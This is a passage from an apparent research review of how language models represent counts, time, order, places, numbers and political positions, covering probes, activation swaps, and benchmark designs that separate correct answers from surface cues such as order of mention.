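An *attention head* is one of several parallel units in a layer that copy information between tokens. Heads in the first layer each roughly estimate the number of tokens since the last line break, multiply it by an average token length of about four characters, and correct for recent tokens that were unusually long or short. The sum of five such heads predicts the number of characters since the line break with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.

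When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a curve that twists through six dimensions. A linear probe for the count still scores 0.985, so a high probe score doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line. Ten features of the activations each respond to a range of counts, like place cells along a track, and the ranges get wider as the count rises.

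*Comparing the count with the width.* The model stores the width of earlier lines at the line breaks, on a similar curve. An attention head computes a vector called a *query* from the current token and a *key* from each earlier one, and attends most to the tokens where the two vectors have the largest inner product. Certain heads rotate the two curves so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. A simplified version shows why this works. Place a count of i at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle and a width of k at 2k degrees, then rotate the counts by 16°. The inner product is

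cos(2i + 16 − 2k)°

The inner product is largest when k − i = 8, so the same head can detect that eight characters remain in a line of 50 or a line of 100. If both quantities lay on a straight line, the inner product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the end of the line. Curvature therefore helps the model detect how many characters remain.

One such head's outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters are too similar to distinguish the two. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs gives each number of remaining characters its own position on a curve in two dimensions.

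Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the expected next word vary along roughly perpendicular directions. A single weighted sum, word length minus characters left, is therefore enough to decide whether the word fits. With 8 characters left and a space counted in each word's length, "aluminum" gives 9 − 8 = 1, so the line should break, while "tin" gives 4 − 8 = −4, so it fits. On real text, a linear boundary of this kind scores a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't in 91% of random pairs.

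Gurnee and colleagues tested the count by ablation and by swapping. Removing the dimensions that hold it, at one early layer, made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Removing the same number of random dimensions served as the control. To swap in a different count c, they used

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where a is the activation in the "aluminum" sentence, μ₄₂ is the average activation for a count of 42, and μ_c is the average for the new count. They made this change at the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers and tried a range of values for c. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same two tests succeeded for the number of remaining characters, where the swap should produce a line break only if the new remainder is too small for the word.

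These swaps avoid a problem with steering. Steering along the linear probe's direction would move the activation off the curve, to a point that doesn't correspond to any count, whereas a swap moves it from one point on the curve to another. Gurnee and colleagues needed more than probes and swaps to find the curve. They had first tried using only those two methods, but made little progress because, as with black and white in Othello, they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

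Their account also predicts mistakes. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend instead to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to computer code. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" sentence without changing the length of the line, the model stopped predicting the line break. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mainly pairs used in code. Pairs that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to have a larger effect.

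This is close to Harding's condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent. The marker apparently causes the model to represent the wrong line length, and the output matches that wrong length. Restoring the true count inside the model and seeing the line break return would complete the repair experiment. The main weakness is that the swaps cover only one sentence in one commercial model, although the ablations cover more text.

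### Changing a person's year of birth

When a model states a year of birth, a researcher can compare the edit with the number itself, whereas a line break shows only whether the count was above or below a threshold. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked models about numeric properties of people and things. They used partial least squares regression to find the directions in the activations that varied most closely with the numbers the models gave. They then edited activations along single directions, and the answers changed correspondingly in all the language models they examined.

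The result shows more than Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with one date neuron and three works, because the answers have to move up or down with the edit. But the edits also had large side effects. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions may encode general ranges of numbers rather than years of birth in particular. If so, the edit might make the model's answer a larger number without changing what it represents about the person.

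These results leave open whether the positions of Albert Einstein and Karl Popper along the birth-year direction determine which of them the model says was born earlier. If moving Popper's activation to an earlier year made the model name him, a general tendency towards smaller numbers would be a poor explanation, because the answer is a name rather than a number.

### Which passage came first

Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, looked for an internal code for temporal order. They gave two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the whole text of Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, then quoted two 50-word passages and asked which came first. Both models, like 97 people who had recently read the book, did better when the passages were farther apart and reached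 at least 70% accuracy for the most distant pairs.

A reader can often work out the order from the plot, since a murder comes before its solution. To remove this clue, Pink and colleagues cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks. The models' accuracy hardly changed. This result also makes it unlikely that the models relied on having seen the novel in training.

Pink and colleagues searched for a time code using a text with no plot, 60,000 random English nouns. For each attention head, they averaged the vectors the head stores when the model first reads a passage, and separately averaged the head's output when the passage appears again in the question. They took the first principal component of these averages as a candidate time direction, and used the true order only to decide which end was early. They then tested the same direction on shuffled versions of the novel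 and on a transcript of the House of Commons, scoring the order with Kendall's τ. A direction that works on these texts too can't depend on the vocabulary of a particular text.

Many heads stored information about order on first reading, but one head in each model stood out because its stored vectors and its output at the question shared the same time direction. In the smaller model this was head 11 of layer 8, which placed an average of 64% of its attention on the passage's original location. In the larger model it was head 21 of layer 14, which placed an average of 39% there. Pink and colleagues conclude that these heads attend to the original passage and retrieve a signal of when the model read it.

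The time direction doesn't seem to come directly from the model's built-in method of marking token positions. With that method switched off in the smaller model, the same head still had a time direction similar to the original (cosine of 0.69). An untrained model showed little sign of such a direction, so it is probably learned.

They removed the time direction from the head's output, but only at the words of the two quoted passages in the question, so the model still read the novel normally. Accuracy fell by 10–15%, to near the 50% expected from guessing. In the smaller model they repeated this for every head, each with its own time direction, and found only one that the model needed for high accuracy. In the larger model they tested 180 heads, and removing the time direction from some of the others improved accuracy.

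They also multiplied the time component by a range of factors, with random directions as a control. In the smaller model, a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%. This gain is important because, unlike a decline after ablation, it can't be explained by damage to the model.

Neither result shows that the model's answer follows the content of the code. Swapping the time components of the two passages would test that. If the model uses them to determine order, its answers should reverse and its accuracy should fall well below 50%, whereas merely damaging the model would leave accuracy near 50%.

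The evidence from other models and tasks is preliminary. With much shorter texts, removing the leading head lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in a Mistral model and from 65% to 60% in a Qwen model. When the smaller Llama ordered four passages from a text of 25,000 words, removing its head lowered τ from 0.31 to 0.11. With a text of 500 words, τ fell only from 0.63 to 0.54, so the model probably has other ways of ordering passages that are close together. The code represents the order in which the model read things, which may be unrelated to how it represents the order of historical events.

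### What each edit could predict

The studies differ most in how precisely the researchers could say beforehand what the output should become:

| Study | New content given to the code | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues | A changed square | The complete set of legal moves |
| Gurnee and colleagues | A different character count | A line break or none, depending on the count |
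| Heinzerling and Inui | A higher or lower value | A higher or lower number |
| Pink and colleagues | None: they removed or amplified the code | Worse or better accuracy |
| Baumgartner and colleagues | None: they erased the direction words | Accuracy that survives if the network no longer needs them |

The Othello experiments give the strongest evidence that a model uses its internal code, because a network that the edit had merely damaged would almost never produce the right set of moves by accident. The character-counting study predicts less about each output, since a line either breaks or doesn't, but it partly compensates by explaining the steps between the count and the decision and by predicting which inputs will cause mistakes. Heinzerling and Inui show that an edit can control a number, but the side effects make the result hard to interpret. Pink and colleagues have good evidence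 that their models need the time direction, and weaker evidence about what information the models get from it. For the grid, whether the model uses the coordinates remains untested.

Researchers can make precise predictions in Othello because the rules determine the legal moves for any board, including one that exists only inside the network. The grid and the passages have equally definite rules, so researchers could apply the stricter test to both without a new theory of how the models work. They could move a point on the grid or swap two of the times in a passage.

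## Tasks that separate the right answer from surface cues

Researchers can also test a model without looking inside it by asking questions and scoring the answers. For many commercial models, outsiders have no other option. But a model can often answer correctly without representing the place, amount or order in question. For example, most stories present events in the order they happened, so a model that always answers with the order of mention will do well on most questions about the order of events. A good test therefore varies the correct answer independently of such cues, which include wording, format, order of mention and the position of the correct option.

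### Crossing event order with telling order

In one example, Mira paints a fence and repairs a bicycle. She could do these in either order, and the task is to determine which she did first.

| | Painting mentioned first | Repair mentioned first |
|---|---|---|
| Painting happened first | Mira painted the fence before she repaired the bicycle. | Mira repaired the bicycle after she painted the fence. |
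| Repair happened first | Mira painted the fence after she repaired the bicycle. | Mira repaired the bicycle before she painted the fence. |

A model that always names the event mentioned first gets both "before" sentences right and both "after" sentences wrong. It scores 50% if the four sentences are equally common, but 90% if nine out of ten questions use "before".

Comparing the two kinds of sentence gives a rough idea of how much a model relies on order of mention. Suppose it understands a sentence with probability r. When it doesn't, it follows the order of mention with probability c and otherwise guesses. Then

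accuracy when the orders agree = r + (1 − r)(1 + c)/2

accuracy when they conflict = r + (1 − r)(1 − c)/2

Adding the two scores and subtracting 1 gives r, the share of sentences the model understands. If a model scores 95% when the orders agree and 65% when they conflict, r is 0.60. The gap between the scores equals (1 − r)c, so c is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The model averages 80% but understands only 60% of the sentences. The calculation assumes that both kinds of sentence are equally hard to understand, which may not be true.

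A test that controls for one cue can still leave another that predicts the answer. In the table, the order of mention matches the order of events in every "before" sentence and conflicts with it in every "after" sentence, so a model could answer every item correctly by reversing the order of mention whenever it finds the word "after". That rule would give the wrong order for sentences such as "Before she repaired the bicycle, Mira painted the fence".

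### What wrong and right answers leave open

A model that fails on the conflicting sentences may lack an internal code for the order of events, have one but not use it for this question, or misinterpret the question or the required answer format. Probes help with the first possibility, since a code that a probe can read is present in the model. Interventions and further training can show whether the model is able to use that code. To check for misinterpretation, a researcher can ask an easy question in the same format or ask the same question in a different format.

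Success in all four cells rules out order of mention as the explanation. The model could still answer correctly from a single stored link, "painting before repair", without placing the two events on a timeline. It could also be using cues that the researcher never varied.

### Stories told out of order

For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues wrote 360 short narratives to test five language models. The narratives rarely give dates and instead place events relative to one another, as in "two weeks after the interview". Each model received a narrative with a list of its events, typically 17, and had to fill in a table with the relation between every pair. There were 13 possible relations, because events take time and one can overlap or contain another as well as come before or after it.

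Much of the initial failure came from formatting errors rather than mistakes about time. The models often wrote rows with one or two symbols too many or too few, and the scoring program discarded every such row. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, got only 45% of all pairs right, while answering "before" every time would have scored 61%. When the researchers recovered the readable parts of the faulty rows, DeepSeek matched that baseline. It was right on 75% of the pairs it had answered in the required form.

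For pairs where one event came entirely before the other, accuracy was lower if the passage told them in reverse. These figures count missing answers as wrong:

| Model | Told in order | Told in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 45.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 25.7% | 17.5% |

(The fifth model, Mistral-Nemo, produced almost no usable answers.)

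The models were also given a list of the events, which was a second cue and followed the telling order for 93% of pairs. Sakhawat and colleagues therefore split the answered pairs by whether the telling order and the list order each matched the true order. DeepSeek was right on 91–92% of pairs when at least one matched, and on 74% when neither did. GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern, with 71% right when neither matched. Gemini did badly whenever the list put the later event first, whichever event the story told first (38% and 23% right).

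Their first regression found no significant effect of reversed telling, but they warn that it could not have found one because it controlled for the correct answer. They scored each pair only in list order, asking how the event higher on the list relates to the lower one. The correct answer is "after" exactly when the list puts the later event first, so the answer and the list cue are the same variable. When they left the correct answer out, they found that reversing both orders led to a significant drop for three of the four models, while GPT-6-Luna's drop was not significant.

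The same overlap makes Gemini's result ambiguous. Gemini may have followed the list, or it may just have written "before" too often because that was the most common answer. Shuffling the list would not distinguish these explanations, because the pairs would still be scored in list order. Scoring each pair in both directions would distinguish them, because the correct answer would change while the list stayed the same. For DeepSeek, the existing data partly answer this question. When the list put the later event first but the story told the events in order, the right answer was "after", and DeepSeek gave it about 92% of the time, so a reluctance to write "after" can't explain its trouble with flashbacks.

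This is still weaker evidence than a designed experiment would give. Only about 4,000 of DeepSeek's 47,000 answered pairs had one order matching and the other not. The passages with many flashbacks also differed from the others in size. Telling the same events both ways, as in the Mira sentences, would remove such differences. No real timeline could satisfy the answer keys for 32 of the 360 passages, and the researchers did not measure how well people do.

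The completed tables also allow a check on whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. A single timeline fits every answer in 212 of DeepSeek's 242 complete tables and 19 of Qwen's 114. DeepSeek was wrong about a quarter of the pairs it answered, so consistent answers can still be incorrect.

Sakhawat and colleagues also looked for errors in combining relations, where a model gets A–B and B–C right but A–C wrong, even though A–C follows from the other two. These made up at most about 4% of errors. They conclude that models fail at reading relations from the text, not at combining them. For DeepSeek, the low rate is partly guaranteed, because if a model's answers are consistent, getting the first two relations right means the third must also be right. The low rate is more informative for Qwen, whose answers often contradicted one another.

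### Sequences of pictures

Text usually marks the order of events with words such as "earlier". A researcher can instead show the order in pictures and put those words in a separate statement. *Burn After Reading* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 vision-language models on sequences of mostly five images, taken from cartoons, films and photo albums. One task was to judge whether a statement such as "Fred drove his car before he emptied the groceries" matched the order of the pictures. The researchers made each false statement by swapping the two events in a true one, so both versions contain the same words. They also discarded questions that at least two of three text-only models could answer without the pictures.

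The best model was right 60.3% of the time on statements about two events, where guessing gives 50%. People scored 82.5% on a sample. Song and colleagues also asked the models to match each event to its picture, to check whether they had failed to recognise the events. The best model was still only 62.1% accurate on the questions where it could match both events. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the design shows what kind of mistake the models made.

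The table gives the average for five of the strongest models, where A is the event shown first:

| True version | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before B | 67.8% | 59.7% | 63.8% |
| A. Then, B | 71.5% | 50.5% | 61.0% |
| B after A | 67.2% | 52.0% | 59.6% |
| B. Earlier, A | 74.8% | 38.5% | 56.7% |
| A. B. | 72.9% | 34.4% | 53.6% |

Song and colleagues point out that models did better with "before" than "after", and with "then" than "earlier". They suggest that a statement is easier when it mentions events in the order they happened, and they note similar findings in people.

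The table supports only a weak version of this. A model that accepted a statement whenever the order of mention matched the pictures would get every "before" statement right and every "after" statement wrong, because "after" statements are true only when they mention the later event first. The actual gap in accuracy between the two is four points. Such a model would also get every statement of the form "A. B." right, but these were the hardest. The tendency to answer "true" is much more noticeable. One model with 34 billion parameters accepted every true statement worded with "later" and "finally", but rejected almost none of the false ones.

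The low score for "A. B." may also come from how the models interpreted the task. Two sentences placed side by side suggest an order without stating it. A model that treats the task as checking whether both events occur in the pictures will accept the sentences in either order, so its answers don't show that it can't tell which picture came first.

Writing out the reasoning helped much more with putting shuffled sentences into the order of the pictures. GPT-4o's score rose from 61.5% to 81.4% on that task, but only from 58.3% to 60.4% on statements about two events.

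### Moving the present

Whether an event is past or future depends on when "now" is, so a researcher can change the right answer without changing the event. Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, used passages about people and organisations whose circumstances changed over time. They replaced the names with placeholders, kept the dates, and told the model that the current time was, say, 1905. The model then rated from 0 to 1 how close an event was to the present. They repeated this with different current times, which gave 19,448 pairs of a current time and an event. The model can't rely on a fixed association between an event and "the past", because the same event is sometimes in the future.

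All four models gave their highest ratings to events at the current time, and the ratings fell with distance up to about 50 years in either direction. Beyond that, the ratings became less stable, and Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini sometimes rated very distant events as close.

The events were called T1, T2 and so on, which could have revealed their order. Zhang and Rayz therefore replaced these placeholders with the names of rare animals for one model, Qwen3-30B, and its ratings still fell with distance over the 50 years. The pattern also held within that range when they changed the dates but kept the order of events. These controls make memorised facts an unlikely explanation.

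It is unclear what the ratings measure, because the dates are in the passage and subtracting one year from another is enough to produce ratings that peak at a difference of zero. The question in the prompt is how "close" the event is, but the scale runs from "dissimilar" to "similar". The prompt also doesn't define how many years count as far, so an event 20 years away has no correct rating. Ratings fell faster towards the future than towards the past, which Zhang and Rayz take as a sign that models understand the near past somewhat better, but a higher rating doesn't mean a more accurate one. Asking which of two events is closer to the current time would give each question a right answer, and comparing events on opposite sides of "now" would test whether the models treat past and future alike.

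### Good directions from a bad map

One way to separate knowledge of places from surface cues is to test whether a model can recognise when different routes lead to the same place. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north, east, east". The training data did not include the underlying street map, which had 4,580 intersections.

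The networks passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the map. Nearly all of their predicted turns were legal. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, and a linear probe identified the current intersection from that network's activations 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show why legal moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the state of the game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards, because columns are rarely full. Two boards may differ in a way that only matters many moves later, so a test has to cover moves beyond the next one.

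Two measures, *compression* and *distinction*, separate the right answer from surface cues by comparing the onward routes a network allows after different routes. Going north and then east often leads to the same corner as going east and then north, and from there the same onward routes are possible. *Compression* tests whether the network allows the same onward routes after both. *Distinction* tests pairs of routes that end in different places or have different destinations, where some onward routes are legal after only one of them. *Precision* is the share of the network's differences that are real, and *recall* is the share of real differences that the network reproduces.

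They also forced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one and let the network continue from there.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn legal | About 100% | About 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.99 |
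| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 50% of turns | 0% | 97% |

The fall to 69% is worse than it looks, because few of the routes would have had more than one or two detours. The shortest-route training data works out at about 40 turns per route, so if each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about a third of such routes will have at least one. About a third of the routes failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to make the network fail in most cases, even though a probe could usually recover its location on ordinary routes.

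Finally, Vafa and colleagues drew a street map from the random-walk network's routes. Their program added a street only when no existing street could account for a turn. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over others. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan. So random errors alone don't explain the distortions in the network's map.

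This is strong evidence that the shortest-route network had no usable street map. Its low recall is weaker evidence, because a network trained only on shortest routes should give legal but roundabout turns almost no probability, and the measure counts any turn with a probability below 1% as forbidden.

The evidence on the random-walk network is mixed. It distinguished different places almost perfectly and still reached its destination when half of its turns were replaced, which is hard to do without keeping track of position. Its compression score of 0.50 comes from a strict test. Two routes to the same place should allow the same onward routes, so a pair scores zero if the network allows even one onward route after the first but not the second. That can happen because a turn's probability is 1.1% after the first and 0.9% after the second. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds, but a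 measure of how large the differences were would make the result easier to interpret.

Baumgartner and colleagues also found that, of the networks they trained on small grids, the one trained on random walks coped best with larger grids. Vafa and colleagues saw a similar contrast in two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, while the one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as it was forced to make unusual moves. Expert games and shortest routes leave out most of the situations that follow a bad move, so a network can predict these games and routes well without learning what to do in those situations.

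### Carrying a map over to a new task

A map should also be useful for tasks other than the one it was learned for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a network further on a small amount of data from a new task, then looking at what it predicts for the rest.

The simplest test world is a line of five positions. The network learns from sequences of moves (left, right or stay), where moving off either end is illegal. The researchers then create a task by randomly labelling each position 0 or 1, and train the network on a few labelled sequences. If the network relies on position, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place. They repeat this with many random labellings and compute two scores, each scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. One measures how consistently the network treats sequences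 with the same end position alike, and the other measures how well it distinguishes sequences with different end positions.

Every network predicted legal moves 100% of the time on this line. The transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different positions. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Training on Othello games barely changed the transformer's first score (0.71 untrained, 0.70 trained) and lowered the second from 0.84 to 0.62.

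Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group situations by which moves are legal next. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, so a network that groups this way would tend to give them the same label. In support of this, all the networks confused two situations more often when they had the same legal moves than when they had different ones. When the researchers trained a network to output the full Othello board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

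These results probably mean that the networks have a code for position but that further training on a few examples doesn't build on it. A network that could not distinguish position 2 from position 4 would soon make an illegal move, because two steps to the left are possible only from position 4. In Othello, too, editing the internal board of Li and colleagues' network changed its moves. Whether further training builds on the code matters in practice, because the networks with better scores also did better on new Othello tasks, such as judging which colour has more discs.

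In the study's best-known example, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it to output the gravitational force on a planet, which it did badly even for our own solar system. When they searched for formulas that matched its predicted forces in five other samples, they found five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. The same search recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

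The choice of target may partly explain this failure. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass as long as the star is much heavier. A network that receives only positions may have had almost no way to tell a heavy planet from a light one in the same orbit, and so no way to find the size of the force. This matters less for our own solar system, where each planet's mass is fixed and the training data included some of the true forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that set out to explain the failure, notes that the reason for it was still unclear.

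### Comparing numbers written in different ways

With quantities, the simplest cue to remove is the notation. The straightforward way to compare 5.7 × 10² with 580 is to convert the first number to 570. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested models on 1,600 such pairs, each with only one number in scientific notation. The models had no trouble when both numbers were in the same notation.

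For seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers compared the models' own answers with those of a linear probe. The probe read the activation at the end of the question and predicted which number was larger. They also trained the models themselves on the task:

| Model | Own answers | Probe | Own answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
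| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

GPT-4.1, whose activations the researchers couldn't record, answered 94.2% correctly.

Llama-2 and Mistral scored 50% because they almost always chose the second number. The prompt contained one solved example, and when the researchers swapped the two numbers in it, Llama-2 always chose the first number instead. (The paper's discussion puts the correct answer in the example second, but the prompt it prints has it first.) The example had evidently led Llama-2 to answer by position. Adding examples in which the correct answer alternated between positions removed this bias in Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2. The failure therefore came at least partly from misinterpreting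 the question, which may also partly explain why Cacioli's models compared durations and distances at chance level.

The contrast between the first two columns also overstates how much the models encode but can't output. The probes learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the models had seen only one. After training on the same 8,000 pairs, the models averaged 91.6%, against 96.4% for the probes. A probe can also make the comparison itself. If an activation holds the logarithms of both numbers, a weighted sum can subtract one from the other, and the sign of the result shows which is larger, even if the model never compared them.

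Yuchi and colleagues fitted separate probes for the size of each number and compared the two predictions. For numbers within about 15% of each other, this method did no better than guessing. In four of the seven models, a probe for the comparison itself was much more accurate on these close pairs, which suggests that these models compare the numbers internally.

A probe fitted to Mistral's activations for both ordinary decimals and scientific notation predicted the logarithm of the numbers' size with an R² above 0.998. But a probe fitted only to decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted only to scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. So one direction works for both notations, but much of what a probe learns from one doesn't carry over to the other. On numbers in real scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51.

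To test whether better internal representations lead to better answers, the researchers trained the models again while rewarding activations from which a probe could read the comparison. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, although it fell slightly for Llama-3.1. This suggests a link between the representations and the answers, but the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown how a model uses these activations, because they didn't edit them while it was answering.

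The high scores after training may not show that the model represents magnitude. The researchers generated the pairs separately for each length from two to nine digits, so the two numbers in a pair seem to have had the same number of digits before the decimal point. If so, a model or probe could reach 100% by ignoring the exponent and comparing only the leading digits. For example, it could compare 5.7 × 10² with 580 by comparing 5.7 with 5.80. Pairs such as 5.7 × 10³ and 580, or 9.9 × 10² and 1,200, would test this, because the larger number in each pair has the smaller leading digits.

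## Testing kinship, rank and other domains without physical coordinates

Nothing settles how far apart two politicians stand, or by how much a colonel outranks a major, the way arithmetic settles whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Without measured positions, many of the usual tests are much harder to interpret. Researchers still look for map-like codes in such domains, largely because of a hypothesis about brains. The most detailed experiments so far suggest that language models mostly store newly described relationships as separate links.

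### Cognitive maps of concepts

An animal that knows a maze well can plan a route it has never taken. Psychologists have long explained this by proposing that the animal builds a *cognitive map*, an internal model of how places relate to one another. People make similar inferences about relationships that aren't spatial. Someone who learns that Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol can work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother. Behrens and colleagues (2018), in *What is a cognitive map?*, use the term in this wider sense, to mean a way of organising knowledge for flexible behaviour.

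Grid cells are one reason to take the wider idea seriously. *Organizing conceptual knowledge in humans with a grid-like code* (Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens, 2016) reported grid-like brain signals for an invented two-dimensional concept space. If teas differed only in strength and sweetness, each tea would be a point on a plane. With such a code, adding a spoonful of sugar would shift a grid module's activity in the same way whatever the tea's strength, just as a step north does from any position on a floor.

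If brains reuse a spatial code for concepts, language models might do something similar, but this is only a reason to test them, not evidence that they do. An invented concept space is unusually easy to test because the researchers choose its axes and know where every item lies, whereas nobody has such coordinates for a real family or parliament.

### What the tests lose without a ruler

Surveyors can establish a town's latitude without reading anything about the town, so a probe for latitude has an independent target. An army's regulations put a colonel above a major and a major above a captain, but they don't attach a number to either gap. A researcher who trains a probe to predict 1, 2 and 3 for these ranks has chosen the equal spacing herself. (Some abstract domains, such as musical chords, at least have exact rules of their own to test against.)

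A researcher could ask volunteers to rate the standing of each rank and use their average as the label. But the volunteers formed their opinions in the same culture that produced the model's training text. If a probe predicts the ratings, the activations contain something like those opinions. The result can't show that the model places the ranks correctly, because no fact independent of people's judgements determines their correct positions.

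Votes alone mostly establish the order of legislators' positions. Suppose Ames votes for a bill that Bond and Cole oppose, and then Ames and Bond vote for another bill that Cole opposes. If each bill divides a line of legislators at one point, the order Ames, Bond, Cole explains both votes. Any spacing between the three would explain them equally well, so the votes give only an ordinal scale. Real legislators are less consistent, and statisticians can estimate the gaps from this inconsistency by assuming that people vote less predictably when they are close to the dividing point. The estimates then depend on how quickly that unpredictability is assumed to fade with distance.

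An axis may also track a property that correlates with the intended one. If "president" is more common in text than "clerk", a direction that tracks word frequency can look like one for rank. Approval is harder to separate from rank because it can affect the labels as well as the activations. Writers tend to admire surgeons, and volunteers who rate surgeons' standing may partly be rating how much they admire them. Latitude is similarly correlated with climate, but a researcher can measure both and pick places where they diverge. For rank, she could match words for frequency, as Cacioli did for numbers, and include powerful people whom almost everyone despises and admired people with little power. She would still have to judge who belongs in each group.

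Even when every question has a right answer, correct answers don't show which kind of code a model uses. Suppose a prompt says that Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cal. A model with a coordinate code might put Ann at 3, Ben at 2 and Cal at 1, and compare the positions. A model with pairwise links might store "Ann → Ben" and "Ben → Cal" and follow the links from Ann to Cal. Both would correctly answer all six questions of the form "Is X older than Y?"

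A successful probe doesn't settle whether the activations contain a timeline either. Suppose they contain only two binary features, one for "is older than someone" and one for "is younger than someone". Ann's values are (1, 0), Ben's are (1, 1) and Cal's are (0, 1). A probe that subtracts the second value from the first gets 1, 0 and −1, an evenly spaced timeline, although the activations record only whether each person is older or younger than someone.

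A model's mistakes can hint at whether it uses coordinates or links. With noisy coordinates, distant pairs should be easier to compare than neighbours, whereas with links, distant pairs need a longer chain, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. But some models make too few mistakes to analyse, and distant pairs may be easier for other reasons, so separating the two codes properly requires an intervention.

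### Predicting legislators' voting scores

Political ideology has no physical coordinates, but political scientists widely use DW-NOMINATE scores to measure it. A statistical model estimates these scores from legislators' votes on bills, and legislators who usually vote together get similar scores. The main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) tested whether language models' activations predict these scores.

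The researchers used the 552 people associated with the US Congress of 2019–2021, including the president. They asked three 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna, for a statement by each politician, began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the activations. They then fitted a separate ridge probe to each attention head (Llama-2 has 1,024) to predict the politicians' voting scores, using half of the politicians for fitting and half for testing. The best head's predictions had a rank correlation with the actual scores of 0.85 in Llama-2 and Mistral and 0.86 in Vicuna. With shuffled scores, the correlation was about 0.15. Small neural networks did about as well as the linear probes.

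These figures suggest a finely graded political spectrum, but party labels could account for much of them. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and every Democrat's score lies to the left of every Republican's, which is close to the situation in recent Congresses. A probe that separates the parties perfectly but puts the members of each party in random order has a rank correlation of 0.75. If its ranking has a correlation of r with the true ranking inside each party, the overall figure is

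ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

An overall correlation of 0.85 therefore requires a correlation of only 0.40 within parties. Country labels create the same problem for places, and Barenholtz's remedy applies here too, which is to measure how accurate the predictions are within each group.

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a thesis at Brown University, repeated the experiment and added a useful control. The models had to spell each politician's name backwards, a task with no political content. Nourji also tested 695 members of the European Parliament, whose scores come from their votes by a similar method. These are the rank correlations for the best head:

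| Politicians and task | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, political statement | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, name spelled backwards | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament, political statement | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

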